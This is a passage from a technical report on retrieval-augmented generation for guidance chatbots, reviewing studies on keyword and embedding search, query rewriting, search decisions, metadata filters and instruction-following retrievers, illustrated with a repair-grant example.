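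Tables and flowcharts are harder to prepare, because a number means little without its row and column. DiGiacomo and colleagues removed figures and numerical tables from their long COVID documents, so their system could not use information that appeared only in them. Masimov and colleagues encoded theirs by hand and checked each one against the original, which is reliable but slow.

A third approach stores each whole page as an image. Chen, Cui and Cao (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support*, indexed 7,001 page images from 305 eye-care guidelines. On 16 hard questions, their system scored 0.66 for accuracy against 0.60 for GPT-5.2 without the pages, but only 0.05 for completeness against 0.10. Over all 78 questions, the two scored about the same. Indexing by page still splits a flowchart that continues onto the next page.

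Cross-references cause a similar problem. The model can't determine what "subject to section 4" means if the retriever did not return the passage containing section 4. Whoever prepares the documents can copy the rule, if it is short, into the passage that refers to it, or store a link so that the system fetches both.

### Training the guidance into the model

An operator could train a model on the guidance instead of using retrieval. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, tried both approaches on the 178 official clinical guidelines of Brazil's public health system. They had four language models rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles and questions with answers, then trained a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the rewritten text. A second stage of training rewarded the model for correct true-or-false judgments.

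They then tested it on 890 true-or-false statements, where guessing would score 50%, and on 445 open questions, with GPT-4.1 marking the responses against reference answers. For retrieval, they used either keyword search, which matches words, or semantic search, which matches meaning.

| Set-up | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Trained model | 83.9% | 85.4% |
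| Original model with keyword search | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| Original model with semantic search | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained model with keyword search | 95.3% | 88.8% |
| Trained model with semantic search | 94.0% | 93.3% |

Abonizio and colleagues emphasise that their trained model beat much better-known ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 79.3% and 80.0% without the documents. But the original model with semantic search beat the trained model on both tests, which is more useful to know when choosing between training and retrieval. Combining the two worked better still. The test questions came from the guidelines, so the retriever might do worse on questions in patients' own words.

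Training also had side effects. After the first stage, the model scored only 73.9% on the true-or-false test with keyword search, compared with 90.0% for the untrained model. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the model was partly overriding the retrieved text. The second stage fixed this, but they did not test what happens when a guideline changes. A model trained on the £400 leaflet might still answer £400 even with the new leaflet in its prompt. The first stage also lowered the average score on five other tests from 68.8% to 64.1%. The researchers cut off each guideline at 120,000 characters before the rewriting, so the training material left out about 38% of the original text.

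Updating a trained model means rewriting the changed guidance and training again, whereas a retrieval system needs only a new index entry. A trained model also answers from its own knowledge, so the reader has no retrieved passage to check. But retrieval depends on finding the right passage every time. When the search fails, the original model has to answer from its own knowledge, and it scored only 27.9% on the open questions that way.

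### What expert authorship secures

Documents by recognised experts give the operator a vetted text to start from. Bredehorst and colleagues rated the methods of 21 of their 26 heart guidelines "very good", and 26 web pages on the same subject would be unlikely to do as well. But the guidelines were inconsistent on most questions, so careful work by each body doesn't ensure agreement between them.

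Vetting also covers only the evidence available at the time. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted guideline writing, included a ten-year-old recommendation on lenses for cataract patients that came from a proper guideline. Only 13.3% of assessments accepted it, compared with 66.7% for an updated one.

The experts usually did not write for the public, either. Of the 26 heart guidelines, 25 were for health professionals, who should know what a risk score omits or when a standard dose is unsafe. Chen's system has a separate patient mode that uses plain language and leaves out specific drug doses. The system's designer added those limits, and a chatbot that only reworded the guideline for a patient would not have them.

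## Finding the passages that bear on a question

Once the guidance is split into passages, the retriever ranks them for each question by matching words, comparing meanings or both.

### Matching words

The standard word-matching method, BM25, dates from the 1990s. It looks for each word of the question in the passage and adds up a score for the words it finds. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, used it in a system that answers questions from NICE's clinical guidelines. (The 2020 paper that introduced RAG has a different Lewis as its first author.) In slightly simpler notation, their formula for a passage D and a question Q is

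score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl)), summed over the words q in Q

IDF(q) = log((N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) + 1)

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in passage D, |D| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n(q) is the number that contain q. The operator sets k₁, which limits the effect of repetition, and b, which controls the penalty for long passages.

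A match counts for more if the word is rare in the collection, if it occurs several times in the passage and if the passage is short. In the NICE collection of 10,195 passages, a word found in five passages has an IDF of about 7.5 and a word found in 5,000 has an IDF of about 0.7, so a match on the rare word counts more than ten times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With the NICE system's k₁ of 1.7 and a passage of average length, a second occurrence raises the word's contribution by 46%, and further repeats can't raise it above 2.7 times its value for a single occurrence.

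BM25 suits questions that contain a drug name or a form number. But a question word that is missing from a passage adds nothing to that passage's score, even if the passage contains a word with a similar meaning. When the tenant writes "I rent my flat and earn £24,000", the word "earn" does not raise the score of a passage that refers only to "household income".

### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, which should put "earn" near "income". The system computes a vector for every passage in advance and one for each question as it arrives. It then compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

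cos(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|A| · |B|)

The numbers a₁ to aₙ make up the question's vector A, and b₁ to bₙ make up the passage's vector B. |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0. Real vectors contain many more numbers, from 1,024 to 3,072 in the models that Lewis, Thio and colleagues compared.

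A high similarity score means that a passage is on the right subject, but the passage may still not apply to the person. Lewis, Thio and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a clot-dissolving treatment for someone who has had symptoms for a month. They give the matching recommendation a similarity of 0.95 and a passage on hormone replacement therapy 0.15. But the recommendation is for people whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so it doesn't apply to this patient. The similarity score doesn't reflect that mismatch, so the language model has to detect it from the text of the recommendation.

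### Combining and re-ranking

Hybrid search uses both methods. Their scores are on different scales, so many systems combine the two rankings instead, with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = Σ w / (c + rank), summed over the rankings

The weight w sets how much each ranking counts, and the constant c keeps the very top places from dominating. The NICE system gives embeddings a weight of 5 and BM25 a weight of 1, with c at 40. Suppose one passage comes first by embeddings and 50th by BM25, and another comes third by embeddings and first by BM25. The first passage gets 5/41 + 1/90 ≈ 0.133 and the second gets 5/43 + 1/41 ≈ 0.141, so the second ranks above the first.

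Some systems then re-rank the leading passages with a slower model called a cross-encoder. A cross-encoder reads the question and the passage together, so it can compare their details, whereas an embedding model condenses each passage before anyone asks a question. Because the cross-encoder needs a separate run for every passage, the NICE system uses it only on the top 15, so re-ranking can't promote a passage that the first search ranked lower.

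### Why plain questions miss official text

People who need guidance often don't know its vocabulary. Where an agency writes "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program", for example, most people say "food stamps". In *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch using 51 rules for American federal benefits and 25 questions, each written once in the agencies' language and once in everyday words.

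BM25 put a correct passage in the top five for all 25 official versions of the questions but for only 11 of the plain ones. The official versions shared 63% of their content words with the correct passage, and the plain versions shared 11%. Using a short hand-written list to add official terms to the plain questions raised the number of successes from 11 to 20. The same process produced both the list and the plain questions, so the gain would presumably be smaller with questions from strangers. Even so, such a list takes little effort to write, and an agency's staff can read and correct it.

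Medical text has the same problem. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025) gives the example of a patient's "stroke", which the literature may call a "cerebrovascular accident". It also points out that clinical text can name a condition only to rule it out, which misleads a system that matches words.

Embeddings ought to bridge this gap, but Sapru did not test them, and in one test on official farming advice they failed badly on farmers' colloquial questions. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026) tested searches of 2,882 passages from 284 Bangladeshi publications, using questions in Bengali. The embedding search put the right passage in the top ten for 97.0% of formally worded safety questions but only 9.3% of farmers' colloquial ones. BM25 did so for 53.9% of the formal questions and 52.3% of the colloquial ones. One farmer's question described chickpea leaves turning yellow and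 drooping, while the passage with the remedy was about "wilt disease".

The 9.3% may exaggerate the weakness. Reza and colleagues accepted only one exact passage per question, so a different passage with usable advice on the same crop counted as a failure. Their version of BM25 matched pairs of letters as well as whole words, which may have helped it. Embeddings are also sensitive to their settings, and choosing the wrong task type in the embedding software cut the overall success rate from 46.4% to 6.3%.

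A hybrid did best overall in that test, at 53.9%. Embeddings were also needed when the questions were in English and the documents in Bengali, where they found 42.5% of the passages and BM25 found 0.4%. A hybrid looks like the safer starting point for an operator whose users write in everyday language or in several languages, but these results give little reason to trust any method before testing it on those users' questions.

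### Precision, miss rate and coverage

Few developers test the retriever separately. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG in health care and found that only 47 evaluated retrieval on its own. The others can show that an answer was wrong, but not whether retrieval caused the error.

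*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures based on a list of the facts an adequate answer needs. A passage counts as relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one of those facts.

- Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant.
- The miss rate at k is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant.
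- Coverage at k is the share of the needed facts that at least one of the top k passages supports.

Suppose the tenant has also found an old leaflet offering £400 and asks which amount is right. A full answer now needs all four of the grant's rules. The retriever fetches five passages. One gives the amount as £500 and explains that the 2026 edition replaces the edition that offered £400, another says tenants need the landlord's consent, and the other three are about different grants. Two of the five passages are relevant, so precision is 2/5 = 0.4. They cover three of the four rules, so coverage is 3/4 = 0.75. The question doesn't count as a miss.

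The retriever missed the income limit, so a household with an income of £33,000 would wrongly be told it could get £500 if the model used only these passages. Coverage weights every fact equally, so it would also be 0.75 if the retriever had missed only the note about the old edition, a much less harmful omission.

Low precision is less worrying than low coverage. If only two passages in the whole collection are relevant, precision at 5 can't exceed 0.4 even when the search is perfect. The extra passages do harm only if the model uses anything from them.

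### What medical experts found in the passages

The study by Kim and colleagues, posted in November 2025 and revised in December 2026, is unusually thorough because 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgments of the passages, citations and answers. Half of the 200 questions came from real patients on an online consultation service, and the other half were in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For the patients' questions, doctors had already listed the facts an answer must include. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted those facts from expert explanations.

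For each question, an embedding model designed for medical search fetched 16 passages. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered every question with and without the passages, for a total of 800 answers. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the must-have facts. Nine residents and clinical fellows graded the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

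Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, or about three and a half of the 16. For 31% of the questions, none were relevant. Together, the passages supported an average of 40.7% of the must-have facts, so even a model that used them perfectly would have needed its own knowledge for the rest.

Both models then used the available passages poorly, citing more irrelevant ones than relevant ones. The passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the must-have facts, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%. Llama also produced many references that the experts could not verify.

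Retrieval made the answers slightly worse, although people adopt RAG to reduce errors. The share of answers without a factual error fell by up to six percentage points, and completeness fell by up to 5.3 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because six points is 12 answers out of 200, and experts who graded the same claims agreed only moderately about which were factual.

Some errors can be traced to the retrieved passages. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama included material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy because the retriever had returned passages about her. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. More generally, claims that cited an irrelevant passage were less often factual. This may be partly because hard questions lead to both bad passages and bad answers. But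 difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models left out essential facts that they had included when answering the same question without documents.

The collection combined research articles, textbooks, clinical reference articles, guidelines and the whole of Wikipedia, and guidelines made up only about 1% of it. A chatbot that searches only a benefits office's guidance won't return passages about comic-book characters. But when Kim and colleagues later removed Wikipedia and the research articles from an improved version of the system, leaving textbooks, reference articles and guidelines, it did worse on difficult published cases than the models did with no documents.

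### Two repairs and who benefits

Kim and colleagues then tried two existing techniques. In the first, query rewriting, the model drafts an answer without documents, and the system searches with that draft instead of the question. The draft should resemble the medical text more closely because it contains vocabulary and reasoning that a patient's question lacks.

The second technique filters the passages with a small model, trained on 3,200 of the experts' judgments to decide whether a passage contains evidence needed to answer the question. The filter checks the top 256 passages and keeps the highest-ranked ones that pass. It was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of relevant passages kept. GPT-4o scored 0.44 without this training.

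They tested the combination on 2,374 new questions from five medical exams and question sets. These are the average accuracies, with the models in order of how well they did without documents:

| Model | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
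| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Filtering and rewriting together beat standard retrieval for every model, and each helps by itself. The smallest Llama scored 57.8% with filtering alone and 58.7% with rewriting alone. The same model gained more on 2,019 real dermatology records, where its first-choice diagnosis was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval.

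The two strongest models did no better with retrieval than without it. Standard retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points on these questions and by 5.0 points on 1,278 difficult cases from medical journals, and the repairs recovered most, but not all, of the loss. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of the established medicine in such collections, so the passages add little and the irrelevant ones can still mislead the models.

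That explanation seems right, and it limits how far the result applies to guidance. However much medical knowledge a model has, it won't include a grant's rise from £400 to £500 last month. Kim and colleagues make the same point about new guidelines and hospitals' own protocols, which exam questions rarely cover. For well-established advice, though, a builder should compare the system with the same model without documents, and repeat the comparison whenever the model or the collection changes.

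Retrieval was still unreliable after the repairs. Experts read the top eight passages for 27 of the journal cases. Coverage rose from 33.6% to 41.1%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage also rose, from five to six. More than a third of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. Searching with a draft is risky because a wrong draft retrieves evidence for the wrong answer. In one child's case, the draft favoured a parvovirus infection, so the search looked for that, and the model received no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

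### The NICE guideline system

Lewis, Thio and colleagues report very different results for their NICE system. They split 300 guidelines into passages, mainly at the headings, and tested the search on 7,901 questions, each with one correct passage. The table gives the share of questions for which the search ranked that passage first, in the top five or in the top ten.

| Search method | First | Top 5 | Top 10 |
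|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% |
| Best embedding model | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| The two combined | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| The two combined, with re-ranking | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Adding BM25 to the embeddings made almost no difference here. Re-ranking was worth more, especially for getting the correct passage into first place.

OpenAI's o4-mini answered 70 questions that the researchers had selected, and another language model scored the answers for groundedness. They scored 99.5% when o4-mini had the ten best passages and 34.8% when it didn't. A model that hasn't seen the passages can lose points for true claims that they don't contain, so the lower score doesn't mean that two thirds of its claims were false.

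Seven British clinicians then graded two models on the same 70 questions. They put accuracy at 96.6% for o4-mini and 98.7% for GPT-4.1. On average, each clinician marked three of o4-mini's answers and one of GPT-4.1's as unsafe, even though o4-mini had the highest groundedness score. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete, for example leaving out some of the criteria for cancer screening. The groundedness score could not reveal these omissions because it covers only the claims an answer makes.

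### Whether the test questions explain the difference

Lewis, Thio and colleagues made the 7,901 questions by giving a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, one passage at a time and prompting it to write a question that a professional or a patient might use to find that information. The passage then counted as the correct result for that question. This method is quick and cheap, but it makes the search easier in three ways. The model writes each question with the answer in its prompt, so it tends to reuse the answer's terms. Every question has an answer in the collection, and retrieving one passage is enough to count as success.

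The 70 selected questions have some of the same features. One asks which factors identify babies at increased risk of "significant hyperbilirubinaemia", a phrase the guideline itself uses. A parent would be more likely to ask why the baby looks yellow. Each of the 70 also needed only one guideline, and the researchers did not systematically test questions the guidelines can't answer. They acknowledge these limits and attribute most failed searches to vague questions rather than to the retriever. That explanation is not very reassuring, because the public asks vague questions.

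Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured how much a retriever's performance is overstated when the test questions are generated from the documents it searches. They built a chatbot for a Warsaw university faculty and tested its search on 1,851 questions that a language-model tool had written from the documents, and on 322 that 89 students had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8 and were sometimes as short as "Timetable?"

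Depending on the search method, the right page was in the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions and 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The students' figures cover only the half of their questions that a single page could answer. The rest needed live or personal information or were too ambiguous to match to a page. Returning the same five popular pages for every student question would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best search method.

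The generated questions also favoured the wrong design. They made hybrid search look best, but on the students' questions it was no better than embeddings alone and took 1.7 times as long on the same software. (The students may have been terser in a survey than they would be with a chatbot, so the real gap could be smaller.)

A drop of that size could account for the whole difference between the two medical studies. The NICE search put the correct passage in the top 15 for 99.5% of questions, while the search in the study by Kim and colleagues returned something relevant in the top 16 for 69%. The gap is about 30 points, and the scores in Warsaw fell by 29 to 37. But the medical studies also differ in other ways. The NICE system searched 10,195 passages, and the other searched more than 50 million. Many of the exam questions describe a patient, and the facts that settle the diagnosis may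 not resemble the description. The way the questions were written probably explains a large part of the gap, and testing the NICE system on real patients' questions would show how large.

The tenant needs several rules, and a search with a higher hit rate on such questions could still miss some of them. A test with one correct passage per question would count the search as a success even if it never found the income limit.

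Generated questions sometimes make a search system look worse than it is. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search in Denmark's national encyclopedia, whose users mostly type short phrases such as "human anatomy". The generated questions used broader vocabulary, and over 90% of them appeared to need help from a language model, such as a draft answer to search with. With real users' questions, plain hybrid search returned at least one source 72.2% of the time, so only 27.8% needed that help.

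Hussain and Nielbo therefore run the quick search first and use the language model only when that search returns nothing, which made the system 31.8% faster than using drafts every time. This works in a system that sometimes returns no passages, but it would not have helped with the poison ivy question, where the retriever returned a full set of passages, some of them about the wrong Poison Ivy.

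Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions before launch from the people who will use the system. With a hundred questions, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points either way. That is too imprecise for choosing between two good retrievers, but enough to detect a drop of 30 points. For guidance documents, someone who knows the rules should also list the facts each answer needs, so that the test can measure coverage.

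## How prompts change which passages are retrieved

In a plain RAG pipeline, the system prompt does not affect the search. The retriever receives only the user's question, and the system adds the operator's instruction after retrieval, when it builds the language model's prompt. In the formula r = G(i, D_k, q), the passages D_k depend on the question q but not on the instruction i.

Suppose an operator leaves both editions of the repair-grant leaflet in the index and adds "Prefer the latest edition" to the system prompt. When someone asks, "How much is the repair grant?", the search query is the same as it was before the change. If the search returns both editions, the instruction may help the model choose the newer figure, £500. If it returns only the old edition, the model has no later edition to use. An operator who happens to test with a question that retrieves both editions will conclude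 that the instruction works.

To change what the system fetches, the words have to reach the search itself.

### The user's own words

The user's wording affects which passages every retriever returns. If a tenant types "repare grant", a word-matching search without spelling correction matches only "grant", which appears in every grant leaflet.

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the language model also chooses when to search. It used questions from six standard test sets, reworded without changing their meaning. On questions that need two or more facts, one system's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when software inserted spelling errors. Its accuracy also fell when it used embeddings to search by meaning, from 59.2% to 45.8%. The inserted errors ("the directer of filme") were worse than those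 most people make, so ordinary typos probably do less harm.

### Rewriting the question

Many systems have a language model turn the user's message into a search query. The operator can instruct that model, so here an instruction does affect retrieval. For example, the tenant's message is "I rent my flat and earn £24,000. Can I get the repair grant?" Told to use official vocabulary and to search separately for amounts, income rules and conditions for tenants, the model might write three queries:

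- repair grant amount
- repair grant total household income limit
- repair grant tenants landlord consent

The second query should find the income limit, which the original message could easily miss. An instruction to keep queries as short as possible might instead produce "repair grant tenant", which leaves out income.

The best prompt for rewriting a query depends on the retriever. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt. The general prompt offered five rewriting strategies without identifying the retriever. The exploratory prompt named the retriever and described how it worked, but left the model to find a strategy. The specific prompt told the model to write keywords for BM25 and, for the embedding model Contriever, to invent a passage resembling the answer. The table gives average scores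 from 0 to 100, which are higher when the right passage ranks near the top.

| Retriever | No rewriting | General | Exploratory | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 | 56.2 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models have already learned how BM25 works, because so much has been written about it, and need more help with Contriever. This is plausible, although the two best prompts for BM25 differ by less than one point.

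These gains came from training as well as prompting. The researchers started with the three prompts and trained the rewriting model by rewarding it whenever its query ranked the right passage highly. When they gave similar prompts to a model without this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash, its rewrites lowered Contriever's average on another group of tests from 28.8 to 27.0 with the general prompt and to 27.4 with the specific one. The trained rewriter raised the average to 35.0. Rewriting without this training can still help, as searching with a draft answer did in the medical study by Kim and colleagues, but an operator should test it against the user's original words before adopting it.

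Small changes in a query's wording can greatly affect retrieval. For a question in the study by Yuan and colleagues about whether it is possible to be white and Latino, the rewrite "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542 out of 1 with Contriever, while "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965.

A rewriting model may also use earlier parts of the conversation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated. Most of the terms in the first search query could be traced to the conversation so far, and a smaller share to the latest message. Using earlier messages helps if the tenant mentioned a partner's earnings ten minutes ago, but it could hurt if they had been asking about a different grant.

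### Deciding whether to search

Some systems let the model choose whether to search. If the prompt says "Search only if you are unsure", a model asked "How much is the repair grant?" might not search, and would then answer £400 from its own knowledge without expressing any doubt.

Amani and colleagues measured how much such instructions matter by giving each of three OpenAI models the search instructions written for the other two. The instructions came from system prompts that other people had reverse-engineered and published. The table shows how many of the same 1,000 prompts led to a web search.

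| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's | With o4-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The instructions had some effect on how often the models searched, most clearly for o4-mini, whose searches fell from 634 to 478. But the choice of model mattered much more. Even with the instructions that produced the fewest searches, o4-mini searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. An operator who upgrades the model but keeps the same prompt could therefore get very different search behaviour.

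Model size can have an even larger effect. In *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), the 3-billion-parameter version of one search agent made 284 searches over about 7,400 questions, while the 7-billion-parameter version made about 21,700.

The user's wording also affects whether a model searches. Jang and colleagues had people rewrite each question twice without changing its meaning. For up to 55% of questions, depending on the test set, at least one rewrite changed whether a Qwen model searched.

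Searching more often doesn't guarantee better answers. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had searched, this time with search turned off, and a language model scored the answers. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 without, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. But the open web contains much weaker material than a vetted collection, so this result is a poor reason for a guidance chatbot to skip its documents. It is safer to search for every question about the guidance and let the model decide only what type of message it has received, as GOV.UK Chat's router does.

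### When the user starts with a wrong guess

People's questions often include what they already believe. Suppose the tenant writes, "I think the repair grant is £400, but I'm not sure. Can you check?" The model may then search for "repair grant £400" instead of "repair grant amount", and that query matches the old edition better than the passage with the right amount.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) shows at which stage such a guess causes errors. The researchers generated small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could already know the answers. Each model wrote its own queries, saw short extracts from the results and chose which documents to open. The researchers added a wrong guess to the question and recorded whether the search still returned a document with the right answer, whether the model opened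 it, and what the model answered.

The wrong guess made two OpenAI models less likely to retrieve any document supporting the right answer, by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their accuracy fell by 43.5 and 42 points, respectively. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved the right evidence but opened it much less often. MiniMax M2.5 opened it nearly as often as before, but in 45% of the cases where it did, its answer still appeared to adopt the wrong guess. Three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable effect.

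The search tool matched keywords, so part of the retrieval effect may come from repeating the guessed name in the query. This makes little difference to an operator, because many real systems also match keywords.

Xiao and Yu added a system prompt instruction telling the model to search for evidence against its leading answer. This raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and the rate at which it opened contrary evidence by 22.5 points. MiniMax also opened contrary evidence more often, by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. MiniMax was already reading the right document and answering wrongly, so more searching could not help it.

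Earlier searches can also keep a model searching in the wrong direction. When the researchers started sessions with ten unproductive searches, Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in only 23.5% of cases, compared with 87% after ten irrelevant searches of similar length. The effect was much smaller for the other models. Someone who has spent several messages on the wrong grant might do better to start a new conversation.

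### Filters that the user can see

A metadata filter removes passages by their labels before ranking. It is the most direct way to achieve what "Prefer the latest edition" was meant to do. The query is still "How much is the repair grant?", but the search now covers only passages whose rules are in force today. If the labels are right, the £400 edition can't appear, even if it closely matches the query.

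Filters can also remove passages that the reader needs. If the tenant's message sets the filter to "tenants", the filter keeps the passage on the landlord's consent, which has that label. But the passage with the amount and the income limit may have no label saying which readers it applies to, because it applies to everyone, and a strict filter would remove it. The operator needs to label general rules as applying to tenants too, or have the filter let unlabelled passages through.

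In *GuidedRAG*, Jansen op de Haar, Stähle and Gatti (2026) propose letting users set these filters themselves. Before the search, the user can choose a subject, date range, source or category, and the system then ranks only the passages that fit. The interface can make this easier, for instance by letting people pick a place on a map. For the grant, it might show "Current rules, home repairs, all households" above the question box and let the user change each item. Users can then correct a wrong filter, which they couldn't do if the system rewrote their query without showing them.

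A test of the idea used 300 Wikipedia articles about the Roman Empire and 600 factual questions. At least one of the top five passages contained the answer for 59.7% of the questions with plain retrieval, and for 68.2% when the search was narrowed to the right subject.

That gain is probably close to the best case, because the researchers took the right subject from the dataset instead of asking users to choose it. When software inferred the subject from the question, the best method was right only 56.8% of the time. No users took part in the trial, so it doesn't show how often people would choose the right subject. A new parent who doesn't know which department pays a benefit would need a filter with an obvious "not sure" option.

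### Retrievers that accept instructions

Another approach is to put the instruction in the query. "Repair grant amount" becomes "Repair grant amount. Passages from replaced editions are not relevant." A retriever that could process the instruction correctly would rank the old leaflet lower, but one that only matches words might rank it higher, because a page about a replaced edition is likely to contain those words.

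*FollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retrievers follow detailed instructions, and most did badly. The test used news articles and the instructions that professional assessors follow when judging which articles are relevant. For a question about the Channel Tunnel's effect on Britain, for example, the assessors had to exclude articles about construction costs and schedules. Two experts narrowed the instructions for 104 questions so that some previously relevant articles became irrelevant. A retriever that followed the new instructions should have ranked those articles lower.

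Their measure, p-MRR, compares each such article's rank under the original instruction, R_og, with its rank under the new one, R_new:

p-MRR = 1 − R_og / R_new, if the article falls or stays where it was

p-MRR = R_new / R_og − 1, if the article rises

If the old leaflet falls from first place to fourth, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If it rises from fourth to first, the score is 1/4 − 1 = −0.75. A fall from 99th to 100th scores only 0.01, because few people would notice it. Researchers average the scores for each question, then across questions, and usually multiply by 100. A retriever that ignores instructions scores 0, but so does one whose rises and falls cancel out. *GEM* (2026) points out that a retriever can ignore instructions and still score well on ordinary measures of ranking quality.

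BM25 scored −2.1 and OpenAI's largest embedding model at the time scored −2.7, so on average the articles moved slightly in the wrong direction. The retrievers were mostly using the instructions as extra keywords. FollowIR-7B, which the researchers trained on such instructions, scored +12.2.

FollowIR-7B is a cross-encoder, so it is slow. *Promptriever* (Weller, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024) trained an ordinary embedding model to follow instructions nearly as well. Its training data included passages that answered the question but violated the instruction. Without such passages, a model can ignore every instruction and still do well in training. The instruction-following score rose from −3.1 for a comparable model to +11.2, and performance on ordinary searches hardly changed.

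Later tests suggest that the problem persists. In *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani (2026) gave models a scientific paper and asked for others with a similar background, method or result. The two models that ranked papers best overall, GritLM-7B and GPT-4o, scored +2.02 and +0.97 on a version of p-MRR, while human experts scored +25.3. When asked for papers with similar results, GPT-4o scored −2.39.

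Rewording the instruction or adding a detailed definition didn't improve GritLM-7B's score. Cutting the query down to the sentences about the wanted aspect raised the score to +5.89, but overall ranking quality fell. For the grant, this suggests putting "household income limit" in the query before refining the instruction.

Newer embedding models have a weakness similar to GPT-4o's. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them with about 50 instructions, including the nonsense string "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm". On science questions, the nonsense was among the best-scoring instructions for one of the strongest models. They then added a paraphrase of each question to the documents, which a model told to find answers should pass over. On a standard set of questions, the share for which Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first fell from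 72.4% to 1.4%. Further training with paraphrases as wrong answers brought it back up to 47.0%.

This matters for guidance because official websites contain many lists of questions. A page that contains "Can I get the repair grant?" with a link but no answer could outrank the passage that gives the rules. Fetching several passages gives some protection, since the untrained model still ranked the right paragraph in its top five for 77.8% of the questions.

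Splitting an instruction into separate checks looks more promising. In *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026), one model divides the request into a topic and a list of conditions. A second model estimates the probability that each retrieved passage is useful and the probability that it meets each condition. The system multiplies these probabilities to score the passage. Suppose the old leaflet has a 0.95 chance of being useful, a 0.98 chance of being official and a 0.05 chance of being current. Its score is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. A current leaflet with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.95 scores about 0.84, even though it matches the topic slightly less well.

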